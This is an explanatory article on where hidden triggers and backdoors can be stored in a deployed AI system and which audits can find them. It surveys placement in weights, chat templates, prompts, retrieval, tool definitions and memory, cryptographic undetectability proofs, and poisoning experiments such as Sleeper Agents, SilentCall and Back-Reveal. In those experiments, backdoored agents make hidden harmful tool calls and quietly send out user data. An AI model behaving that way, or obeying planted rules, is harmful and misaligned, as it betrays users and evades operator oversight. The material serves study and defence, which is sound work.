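# Where hidden triggers can sit in a deployed AI system, and which audits can find them

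## The parts of a deployed AI system and where a hidden rule can be stored

A hidden rule in an AI system is a stored condition and the behaviour it switches on, unknown to the system's operator and users. The system behaves normally until an input or circumstance, called the trigger, satisfies the condition. The trigger can be a phrase, a date, a topic or a result returned by a software tool. A hidden rule that someone planted deliberately is called a backdoor.

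Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that security research on hidden triggers has concentrated almost entirely on the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. But a deployed assistant also contains standing instructions, documents, tool descriptions, notes from earlier sessions and the software that ties them together, and any of these can hold a rule. The part that holds a rule is its placement, which determines what an auditor has to open to find the rule and what the operator has to replace to remove it.

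In a harmless but representative example, a company runs a purchasing assistant for small businesses. Somewhere in that assistant is a rule that nobody at the company knows about: "when the user asks about accounting software, recommend vendor X".

### One request, from question to answer

When a user asks the assistant which accounting software would suit a firm of twelve people, the model receives far more than that question. Everything it receives for one response is called the context. The harness is the software that assembles the context, runs the tools and grants permissions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats an agent as a model plus a harness. The model proposes the next step, and the harness controls what the model sees, what it can do and what carries over to later steps.

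OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a well-documented case. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through what Codex collects before the model runs:

- standing instructions, from a file that the user's configuration names or, failing that, from a default text for the model in use
- the tool definitions, meaning the name, description and parameters of each tool; some belong to Codex, some to OpenAI's servers, and some come from outside tool servers that the user has connected
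- a message about file permissions, network access and when to ask for approval
- further instructions from the developer and the user, if there are any, and a note of the current folder
- the user's question

Codex sends the package to OpenAI's server, which puts the pieces in order and adds its own system message. The person running Codex therefore controls the tools and the instructions but not every word that reaches the model.

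The system prompt is the usual name for the standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation, and many products don't keep them in a single file. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds its system prompt from six modules, one of which is memory from earlier sessions. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), its coding agent, Claude Code, draws on a system prompt, project notes, memory and "skills" (short guides that the model opens when a task needs them). Some of its tool definitions stay out of the context until the model searches for them. The purchasing assistant would probably also have a retrieval corpus, a collection of documents in which it would search for passages on accounting software and add a few to the context.

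All this material has to be turned into one sequence of tokens, which are word fragments coded as integers, because a language model works by continuing such a sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes the small program, called a chat template, that writes out a list of messages labelled "system", "user" and "assistant" one after another, with special markers between them. Open-weight models ship with their own template, and the wrong markers make a model perform much worse, so an operator has good reason to leave the supplied template unchanged.

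Now the model computes a response. It may be an answer, or it may be a request to use a tool, say a search of a software catalogue. In the second case the harness runs the search, appends the result to the context and calls the model again, and this repeats until the model produces a message for the user. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, put the loop into one line:

```
x(t+1) = x(t) ∪ { p(t), m(t), o(t) }
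```

Here x(t) is the context at step t, p(t) is the agent's plan, m(t) is what it retrieved from memory or documents, and o(t) is the tool's output. Each step's plan, retrieved material and tool output are added to the context for the next step, so a sentence that enters at the second step can still influence the ninth. In a long session, however, Codex replaces the context with a shorter list of items once it exceeds a set limit, and one of those items is encrypted.

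### The rule, its trigger and the permissions

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, distinguishes the rule from its trigger. The paper analyzes other people's findings and adds no experiments, but its vocabulary is useful. A rule may stay inert forever if its trigger never arrives, and the trigger may do nothing in a system that lacks the rule. In the vendor X case, the trigger is an ordinary question that innocent users will send every day, so the person who planted the rule needs no further contact with the system.

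How much harm a hidden rule can do also depends on the permissions the harness grants. If the purchasing assistant can only write text, the rule produces a biased recommendation. If it can also place orders, the same rule may lead to a purchase. Matsuoka describes how the effects of more dangerous rules range from suspicious text in a chat window, to a harmless failure in a read-only environment, to destruction where the harness offers a command line and cloud credentials. He lists five conditions that data theft requires: the system has access to a secret, the trigger fires, the agent has authority to act, an outgoing path is open, and someone at the other end can receive and decode the result. Removing any one of these stops the leak. From similar conditions, he derives which combinations of controls would block a larger attack.

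How reliable a permission is depends on where it is enforced. In Codex, the permissions message is text for the model, but a sandbox also restricts what commands can do. That sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. If a line in the context asks the assistant to check before ordering, it is only as reliable as the model that reads it, and a hidden rule may have altered that model. A payment service can reject unapproved orders without relying on the model.

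### Durable rules, one-off injections and malware

A web page can contain the sentence "recommend vendor X", and an assistant that opens the page may obey it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It has a similar effect to a hidden rule, but it normally ends with the conversation. To distinguish the two, Matsuoka calls an implant latent if it changes how the system will behave in future runs while staying inactive under ordinary observation, and durable if clearing the current context does not remove it.

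Whether an instruction on a page is a one-off injection or a stored rule depends on what the harness saves. If the assistant reads the page once and keeps nothing from it, the injection is a one-off. If the assistant saves a note that the user prefers vendor X, or if a crawler copies the page into the retrieval corpus, the instruction will return in later sessions. An attacker can use this in two stages, planting the rule through one document and activating it later through another, neither of which looks very suspicious alone.

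Ordinary malware in a model package is different from both. Some file formats, such as Python's Pickle, can execute code while a program loads the model. Conventional software-security tools are comparatively well suited to finding such code, but finding it is not evidence that the model has learned a backdoor.

Chat templates are close to this border because they are programs. A flaw published in 2024 let a malicious template run arbitrary code on the host computer, and isolating the template engine fixes this. Fogel and colleagues study templates that use only standard features of the template language to add an instruction to the context, so a fully patched engine still runs them as designed.

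### A formula for conditional behaviour

Matsuoka writes a hidden rule as a policy with two branches:

```
p_θ(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h)      if T(x, e, m, h) = 1
                      p_benign(a | x, e, m, h)   if T(x, e, m, h) = 0
```

The left side is the probability that the deployed system produces a, which can be a piece of text or an action, given everything to the right of the bar. The other symbols are:

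- θ, the parameters of the model, in other words its weights
- x, the current conversational input
- e, the state of the environment, for instance tool descriptions and retrieved documents
- m, persistent memory or configuration
- h, the state and policy of the harness
- T, a test that returns 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is not

In the example, T returns 1 when x contains a question about accounting software. The malicious branch, p_mal, gives a high probability to answers that favour vendor X, and p_benign covers everything else the assistant does. Both branches depend on the full set of variables, so the biased answer can still be fluent and suit a firm of twelve people. Someone planting a rule wants p_mal to succeed when T is 1, the assistant to be as useful as normal when T is 0, and the rule to rarely activate by accident.

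T takes four arguments, and an auditor who tests the model in a plain chat window varies only one of them. If the vendor X rule also required that a particular catalogue tool be connected, no question typed into that window would trigger it. Matsuoka concludes that tests in a chat interface cannot certify the same model inside a different harness, which follows directly from the formula.

The formula describes behaviour, and rules stored in different places can produce the same behaviour. For example, a rule encoded in θ and one supplied through m can produce identical transcripts. The formula also doesn't match the same paper's list of storage locations. It includes tool descriptions and retrieved documents in e, while the list puts tool descriptions under the harness and retrieved documents under memory. Chat templates and adapters (small files of extra weights that modify a base model)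 have no separate symbol until the appendix. An auditor would do better to work from a list of parts than from the formula.

### Where a rule can be stored, and for how long

Matsuoka supplies such a list, and separately the reset that each location needs. Combined and shortened, they look like this:

| Where the rule sits | Typical carriers | How long it lasts | What must be reset |
|---|---|---|---|
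| Model weights | Poisoned training data, fine-tuning, an adapter, a merged or substituted model | Travels with every copy and survives clearing the context; may survive later tuning or conversion | Replace with a known-good copy and withdraw models derived from the bad one |
| Metadata shipped with the model | Chat template, tokenizer configuration | Travels with the model package while the weights stay unchanged | Reinstall templates and loaders as well as weights |
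| Memory and retrieval | Memory record, document, summary, stored example of past work | As long as the store exists or keeps synchronising; shared stores can spread it | Quarantine the store and rebuild it from records of known origin |
| Harness settings and extensions | Startup prompt, tool definition, skill, plugin | Across turns or restarts, depending on the harness; a common update channel can spread it | Restore signed settings; uninstall and rebuild extensions, and change every credential they could reach |
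| Passing input | Email, web page, tool result | Normally until the context ends, unless something copies it onward | Clear the context and quarantine the carrier |
| Executable code | Unsafe loader, installer, script | As long as ordinary malware would | Uninstall, rebuild the runtime and change credentials |

The paper gives no reset specifically for tool definitions. The closest it comes is recommending that they be signed, fixed at the approved version and approved again after any change. The paper also describes a plausible trade-off between storing rules outside and inside the weights, but it argues for this trade-off without measuring it. Rules outside the weights may be easier to insert and remove, but they leave the model's checksum unchanged. A rule in the weights spreads with each download and remains after the assistant's memory is wiped.

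### The vendor X rule on disk

To store the rule in the weights, someone trains the model on examples in which questions about accounting software lead to recommendations of vendor X. This training changes numbers in the weight files or produces an adapter file that sits beside an unchanged base model. The rule isn't stored as readable text, so searching the weights for "vendor X" would find nothing. A checksum would reveal that the files differ from a reference copy (a version known to be unaltered), if the operator has one. Restoring that copy, or deleting the adapter, removes the rule.

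A rule in the system prompt is a sentence in a text file. The model receives it with every request, including unrelated ones, and checks whether the condition is met. Anyone who reads the file, or a full log of any single request, can see the rule. Deleting the sentence and starting a new session removes the rule, although the sentence may be stored in a skill or project note that the harness merges into the prompt.

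In the chat template, by contrast, the condition is a few lines of program code that check the user's message and add the instruction only when the topic comes up. On all other requests the model receives the same text as it would from a clean template, so a log of ordinary traffic would contain no trace of the rule. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, written for customers who import models into Amazon's Bedrock service, says the template can be stored in chat_template.jinja, chat_template.json, or a field inside tokenizer_config.json. A separate template file overrides the field, so an operator who cleaned only the field could leave the rule running. In GGUF, a popular single-file format for compressed models, the template is a string of text in the metadata, ahead of the weights. Changing the template alters the file's checksum but not the weights, and reinstalling the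 original template removes the rule.

A retrieved document can hold a hidden rule without stating a condition, because the search step acts as the trigger. For example, someone might add a product comparison that praises vendor X to the corpus, where the search software indexes it. A question about accounting software then brings the passage into the context. The model, prompt and template remain unchanged. To remove the rule, the operator has to delete the document and rebuild the index, then look for summaries or memories that the assistant derived from it.

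A rule hidden in a tool definition may leave the operator's own disk unchanged. Many assistants connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. In the procedure described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client asks a server for its list of tools, and the server returns a name, a description and a parameter schema for each. The sentence about vendor X could be in the description of the catalogue search, on somebody else's machine. The list may change over time, and servers that support change notices "should" send them to subscribed clients, which is a weaker requirement than "must". The list may also depend on the client's credentials, so an auditor who connects under a different account could receive different definitions from the ones the assistant gets. The operator can disconnect the server or hold the assistant to a reviewed definition, but cannot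 edit the original.

Agent memory is text that an agent saves in one session and reads in a later one. A hidden rule could be stored there as a short record, such as a note that the company has chosen vendor X for its accounts. The agent may save such a record without anyone typing it. Anthropic explains that Claude Code used to encourage users to save notes by hand but now automatically stores what seems relevant. Deleting the record removes the rule, unless another copy of the assistant shares the same memory and synchronises the record back.

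### Black-box and white-box access

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more. Such an auditor could ask about accounting software twenty times, get vendor X twenty times, and still not know which of the six placements was responsible, or indeed whether there was a rule at all, since vendor X may simply sell a good product. White-box access adds the ability to read the model's weights and activations. (Feng and colleagues use the same two terms for what an attacker can reach, so in this literature it is worth checking whose access an author means.)

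A model's weights are numbers stored in a file, and they stay fixed until somebody changes them. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular input. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2 when its inputs are 3 and 4. With the same weights, it computes −2 when its inputs are 1 and 4. A large model performs this kind of sum billions of times for each token.

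An auditor therefore has to choose an input before reading activations, and the input is the entire context. If the vendor X rule is in the system prompt and the auditor runs the model without that prompt, the activations are those of a model without the rule. If the rule is in the weights, it is present in every run, but the activations may not reveal it when the input lacks the trigger.

A weight-level audit examines the model file, or the model run by itself outside its deployment. A whole-system audit also examines the prompts, template, documents, tools, memory and permissions. An auditor with complete white-box access to the model may still be unable to see the tool server or the memory store. The chat template often comes in the same file as the weights, but an auditor who loads only the weights and formats the test questions with their own template will never run the supplied one.

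## What proofs say about finding hidden triggers

Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, having the right file and reading every number in it is not enough for an auditor to find a backdoor in the weights. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear to be.

### Two meanings of "undetectable"

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) begin *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* with the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, and it can sell this method to applicants. The bank can test the classifier on past applications, but it will learn little about how the classifier handles inputs that almost never occur.

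Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one returns a classifier h. The dishonest one returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key, and whoever holds the key can turn an input into a very similar one on which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test A that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time,

```
| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1] |  ≤  negl(n)
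```

The test A returns 1 when it flags a backdoor. The security parameter n works like the length of a cryptographic key, and negl(n) shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n. The left side is the test's advantage over guessing, so the definition requires every practical test to flag clean and altered models at almost exactly the same rate.

The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for every test with black-box access, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests that receive the complete description of the model. In both cases the auditor receives a single model and has to say which procedure produced it. The white-box guarantee doesn't cover an auditor who also has a reference copy and can compare the two files.

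### A backdoor that queries cannot find

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Without the private key, producing a valid signature is infeasible.

The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside the original model and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. On ordinary inputs the check fails, and the system returns the original model's answer. When the signature is valid, the system instead returns the answer specified in the message.

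This works for any model class because it leaves the original model unchanged. It requires only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and most of cryptography needs at least that assumption. An auditor with query access cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, even if the auditor can also query the original. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help either, because each new one needs a new signature.

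However, Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check, so someone who reads the weights might recognise it and reject the model, although they still couldn't trigger it. Further training can't be relied on to remove the trigger. The same paper proves that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights) leaves it unchanged, whatever the training goal.

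### A backdoor that survives reading the weights

The white-box construction is for a much narrower class of models, which use a method called random Fourier features. The classifier is

```
h(x) = sign( Σ w_i · cos( 2π( ⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i ) ) )
```

Each g_i is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, ⟨g_i, x⟩ is the sum of the coordinates of the input x weighted by those numbers, and b_i is a random offset. Training determines only the w_i.

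The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the customer's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. These look like draws from a bell curve, but for a secret key k, every ⟨g_i, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Because cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), adding k to an input reverses the sign of every term in the sum, so the total changes sign and the classification flips.

The model contains no signature check or other extra component for an auditor to notice. To tell the tampered numbers from honest ones, the auditor would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. That problem is at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

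This backdoor's key leaks more easily than the signature version's, since anyone who sees an input before and after triggering can find the key by subtracting one from the other. The backdoor also applies only to networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights stays random. Training a language model changes all its layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that. They sketch a similar construction for another simple network type, based on a different hardness assumption.

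Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the construction with two standard Python libraries for numerical work, showing that the attack needs no specialised cryptographic software. They ran statistical tests on the weights and outputs and found no difference between clean and altered models. However, a few tests can't show that every efficient test would fail, and the researchers did not reproduce the link to lattice problems.

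All these guarantees fail if the underlying problem turns out to be easy, and whether it is easy is still an open question in late 2026. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, describes a new quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic found no improved attack on mainstream cryptosystems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theoretical basis of those systems. The random-feature proof relies on arbitrary lattices, so it appears unaffected.

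A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the US government's post-quantum standards. The signature construction doesn't depend on any particular scheme, so an attacker could switch to one that remains secure.

### Obfuscated and pre-trained models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) prove that someone could also plant an undetectable backdoor in a deep network, if the developer obfuscates every model before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same thing but its workings are unintelligible. The proof needs a strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, under which nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equally large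 programs that compute the same function. Inspecting all the weights doesn't reveal the resulting backdoor, and seeing triggered examples doesn't help anyone make new ones.

In the paper's version for language models, the attacker also needs a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text, because text has no equivalent of the digits in a loan application that can change unnoticed. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical. The clean model in the comparison is also obfuscated, and developers don't normally release open-weight models in that form. An auditor could refuse obfuscated models, in which case the theorem would no longer apply.

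Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study a more practical case, pre-trained image classifiers. They add a faint signal to the last layers of the network, along a secret direction that involves few coordinates, and cover it with random noise. Finding the signal is as hard as Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slight extra variation in a few unknown coordinates of high-dimensional random data. On a standard set of small images, the trigger worked in 93.5% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the architecture. Across nine combinations of architecture and dataset, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing.

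This result depends on what counts as a "clean" model. A pre-trained model is one fixed set of numbers, so there is no natural distribution of clean models to compare it with. Choudhary and colleagues create one by adding noise to the original weights. They argue that a fair detector shouldn't reject these noisy models because, under certain conditions, they classify every input as the original does. They prove that nobody can efficiently distinguish a model with noise and a backdoor from one with noise alone, but the proof doesn't rule out distinguishing either from the original. A cautious operator might therefore reject any model with unexplained noise in its last layers, though this would also exclude some harmless models. The altered classifiers also lost between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points of accuracy, which an operator with a trustworthy benchmark for the original could notice.

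### When the defender can win

In all of these results the auditor has to judge a model without having seen a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job, which is to decide at run time whether one particular input is a trigger. They set this up as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest yes-or-no function f from an agreed class.
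2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which. The defender can read the whole function and draw further examples of its behaviour.

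With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of success is

```
max( 1/2,  1 − Θ( VC · ε ) )
```

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of answers. Θ leaves out a constant factor. If VC is 1,000, the defender fails roughly one time in a thousand when the backdoor changes one input in a million, but may do no better than chance when it changes one input in a thousand.

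The defender wins by learning what the function should answer on a given input from its answers on other inputs. The defender repeats this with fresh examples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the function's actual answer differs. A backdoor that changes few inputs will rarely contaminate the examples.

The results are different when a defence must run efficiently. Any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently can also be defended efficiently, and small decision trees have a very fast defence when inputs are uniformly distributed. But Christiano and colleagues prove, using indistinguishability obfuscation again, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no single efficient defence can work for every network.

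The positive result assumes that the trigger is chosen at random. If attackers could choose it, they could make the honest and altered functions mirror images of each other, and the defender would have no basis for telling which was which. The person who planted the vendor X rule chose a trigger that ordinary users would supply. An auditor of a real assistant probably can't assume that the trigger was chosen at random.

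Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider a weaker attacker, who can influence training only by replacing part of the training data. The detector gets the trained weights and some clean examples. They require the detector to be universal, meaning that it works for every kind of clean data and every kind of poisoned data that differs enough from it.

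No universal backdoor detector can exist if the number of possible training examples is infinite, because every detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and backdoor. If the number is finite, the training set needed for universal detection grows roughly with the square root of that number. Greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades allow about 10^1888 possibilities, so universal detection would need more than 10^900 training images. These limits hold even if the detector sees all the training data and knows exactly what clean data look like.

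This is a worst-case result, so a detector designed for a known type of attack can still work. If the distribution of the poisoned examples is also known, detection becomes a standard statistical test between two known alternatives. Pichler and colleagues therefore conclude that every successful detector must rely on some assumption about the attacker, openly or not. They also complain that nearly all published defences report results only on backdoored models, not how often they flag clean ones.

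### Blind search and its shortcuts

An auditor who has no suspicious input in hand might try to find the trigger by testing every possibility. Suppose it consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, a realistic size for a language model. The number of candidates is

```
128,000³ ≈ 2.1 × 10^15
```

Testing every three-token sequence from a 128,000-token vocabulary would take about 66 years at a million tests per second. A fourth token multiplies the time by 128,000. An auditor who tested a billion random three-token sequences would have about one chance in two million of finding the trigger. These estimates assume that the auditor would recognise the planted behaviour on seeing it, and that the trigger works in any surrounding text.

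Most triggers that people have built are easier to find than that. An attacker who wants the trigger to look natural will choose ordinary words, and three words from a list of 5,000 make only 1.25 × 10^11 combinations, which takes about 35 hours to search at the same speed. A rule that responds to a topic can be activated by many different sentences. If one in 500 ordinary business questions activates the vendor X rule, a sample of 1,000 has about an 86% chance of including at least one that does. However, a single recommendation of vendor X would hardly look suspicious.

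Partial matches also help auditors find triggers. If half a trigger already shifts the model's output slightly, an auditor with white-box access can adjust a candidate step by step to strengthen the effect. Neural Cleanse, one of the detectors that Choudhary and colleagues tested, uses this idea on image classifiers. For each possible answer, it computes the smallest change that pushes images towards that answer, and it flags the model if one answer needs an unusually small change. The method works well on triggers confined to a small patch but can miss those spread across the whole image. Partial matches can't guide a search for a signature trigger, because an almost correct signature fails in the same way as a random one.

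Matsuoka lists triggers that depend on the name of a connected tool, the permissions granted, or what has accumulated over several turns of conversation. These conditions make the search larger, because an auditor would have to try each candidate phrase in each of those settings.

### Tests that see only the weights

For rules stored outside the weights, the limit on a weight-level audit follows in a few lines. Write the clean system as (θ, c), where θ is the weights and c is everything else: prompt, template, documents, tool definitions, memory and permissions. Someone plants a rule in c and leaves θ alone, so the altered system is (θ, c′). A weight-level test A depends only on θ and on r, the auditor's own test inputs and random choices. Therefore

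```
Pr[ A(θ, r) flags | altered system ] = Pr[ A(θ, r) flags | clean system ]
```

because the two sides describe the same calculation. The test catches altered systems exactly as often as it raises false alarms on clean ones. No hardness assumption is involved, so unlimited computing power wouldn't help. Running the model on a million prompts wouldn't help either, as long as the auditor supplies those prompts, since θ and the prompts together determine how the model responds. The argument stops applying once the test reads any part of c, for example the chat template stored in the same file.

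A weight-level audit can still help an operator who worries about the rest of the system, because it can measure how readily the model obeys instructions planted in a document. The less readily the model obeys them, the less dangerous they are. But the measurement would be the same whether or not the system contains such a document, so it can't reveal one.

The effect on an operator's confidence is easy to calculate. Take five placements: the weights, the prompt and template, the retrieval corpus, the tool definitions and the memory. Suppose each has a 1% chance of holding a hidden rule and at most one of them does, so the total is 5%. A scanner catches 90% of the rules in the weights and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean weights. These numbers are invented for illustration. The scan comes back clean:

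| Situation | Chance before the scan | Chance of a clean result | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the weights | 1% | 10% | 0.10% |
| Rule in one of the other four placements | 4% | 98% | 4.04% |
| No hidden rule | 95% | 98% | 95.86% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the overall chance of a clean result, 97.12%. The scan cut the chance of a rule in the weights by a factor of ten, but the chance of a hidden rule somewhere in the system only fell from 5% to about 4.1%. A perfect scanner would have lowered it to 4.04%.

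After an alarm, the probability that the weights contain a rule would be only about 31%, because alarms occur in 2.88% of cases and real rules in the weights account for just 0.9 percentage points of that. Nobody could do this calculation for a real scanner without its false-alarm rate, and Pichler and colleagues found that these rates are missing from the literature.

The result depends heavily on how the risk is divided among the placements and on whether the placements are independent. If the weights carried a 4% risk and each of the other placements 0.25%, the same clean scan would reduce the total from 5% to about 1.5%. In practice, the placements may not be independent, because a supplier who tampers with the template may well tamper with the weights too. Finding tampering in one would then be a reason to suspect the other.

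### Which sets of controls block every route

If scanning one placement leaves most of the risk, which controls would be enough together? Matsuoka works this out for a severe case, in which a hidden rule causes destructive actions across a large population of agents. Six conditions must hold however the attack spreads:

- I: a hidden rule is present
- D: it survives until someone needs it
- T: a trigger activates it
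- A: the harness grants the agent an effective action
- W: something valuable is within reach of that action
- U: detection and recovery fail to contain the damage

The attack also has to reach many agents, and it can do so by three routes:

| Route | Additional conditions |
|---|---|
| Planted before release | A widely used model or add-on spreads the rule (R_I), and the trigger reaches many agents (R_T) |
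| Seeded after release | Shared memory, documents or settings spread the rule to clean agents (R_S), and the trigger reaches many agents (R_T) |
| Worm | Agents pass the rule or its trigger on to one another (R_P) |

A set of controls is sufficient if it blocks at least one condition on every route. Blocking any one of the six conditions common to all routes is enough. Otherwise, the set must block R_P, because it is the worm route's only other condition. The other two routes share R_T, so the operator can block either R_T or both R_I and R_S. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore any single common condition, {R_T, R_P}, or {R_I, R_S, R_P}.

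Release checks address only R_I. Even if every check were perfect, a clean model could pick up a rule from shared memory the day after installation, and a later message could trigger that rule. For a complete defence, the operator also has to control what gets written to lasting storage and stop agents from infecting each other.

The result is purely logical and treats each control as working completely or not at all, so a filter that stops 95% of triggers doesn't count as breaking T. Matsuoka therefore prefers controls that software outside the model can enforce, such as an approval gate for A or offline backups for U. Showing that no rule is present is much harder to do reliably, because it requires judging the meaning or origin of everything the system stores.

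An approval gate would not stop the purchasing assistant from making biased recommendations, because recommendations need no special permission. The operator still has to keep hidden rules like this one out of the system or find them where they are stored.

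## Experiments that plant triggers in weights and scan for them

The cryptographic proofs about undetectable backdoors assume that the attacker constructs the weights to a special design. In most experiments with language models, the attacker instead trains the model on doctored examples, which tends to leave traces an auditor can look for.

### From *Sleeper Agents* to edited neurons

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They trained some models to answer helpfully unless the prompt contained a particular marker, in which case the models repeated a hostile sentence. They trained others to write safe code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave the next. They then tried to remove these backdoors with supervised fine-tuning (further training on good examples), reinforcement learning, and adversarial training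 (searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model against it). According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), all three methods failed, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process, whereas Souly and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned text an outsider would have to slip into the training data. About 250 documents were enough in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The larger models didn't need more, although they learned from far more text, so an attacker doesn't have to control a fixed share of the data. The planted behaviour was crude, with the model producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, and a subtler behaviour may need more examples.

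In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in agents that use tools. Their agents work normally until the system date reaches a chosen year, then make a harmful tool call alongside the legitimate one without mentioning it in the reply. They made the harmful call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. Across 161 training runs, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, and no run with fewer than 750 succeeded. When poisoned examples outnumbered ordinary ones, the agents began to make the harmful call on ordinary requests too.

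The triggers have also become more natural. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes Back-Reveal, an attack triggered by combinations of one to five ordinary words from a particular field, anywhere in the user's question. The agent then looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it out in what looks like a search request. This is closer to the vendor X rule than the marker in *Sleeper Agents* is, because innocent users supply the trigger.

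In November 2026, Microsoft published two accounts of tampered models. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues present Lazarus, a method that tampers with a model without training it. They directly rewrote a few dormant neurons, units that stay almost inactive on ordinary input.

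*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that researchers planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model for terminal work by changing seven of its more than 12,000 neurons, using 23 example sessions. The backdoor activated in 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the ordinary ones. A 27-billion-parameter model was harder to alter. Editing six of its neurons gave an attack success rate of 51% with 23 examples and 84% with about 2,400. The article also reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

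### Altered weights, recovered triggers and live alarms

Researchers who report that they "detected" a backdoor may mean any of three things. They may have found that someone altered the weights, without learning what the alteration does. They may have found the trigger, or something close enough to set off the behaviour. Or they may have noticed the backdoor activating on a particular input.

Suppose the purchasing assistant's weights contain the vendor X rule. A checksum mismatch shows only that something changed, possibly through a harmless conversion. If the auditor discovers that questions about accounting software lead to vendor X, the operator can search old logs for affected customers. An alarm during a customer's conversation lets the operator block that answer, but the alarm can't sound until a customer has supplied the trigger.

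*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) reports that three methods detected SilentCall: monitoring tool calls at run time, sampling the model's output with extra randomness, and auditing the distribution of its weights. Standard alignment benchmarks did not detect it.

### Reconstructing triggers from memorised training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. It needs the model files but no reference copy, no triggered examples and no further training. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, which in a backdoored model can include the poisoned examples. The scanner works in four steps:

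1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings, because the model's continuations often reproduce training examples.
2. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar outputs, and looks for fragments that recur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group.
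3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, places each one before some ordinary questions, and computes a suspicion score. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. If at least one candidate changes the answers enough, it flags the model.

The score in the third step combines three regularities that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in backdoored models:

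```
L(x) = average over prompts p of [ γ·A(x,p) + δ·H(x,p) + ζ·D(x,p) ]
```

Here x is the candidate trigger, and a low L is suspicious. A measures how strongly the question's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. It is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the question. H is mainly the uncertainty of the output, which falls when a rule forces a particular response. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer when the candidate is present. The Greek letters are weights that the researchers set.

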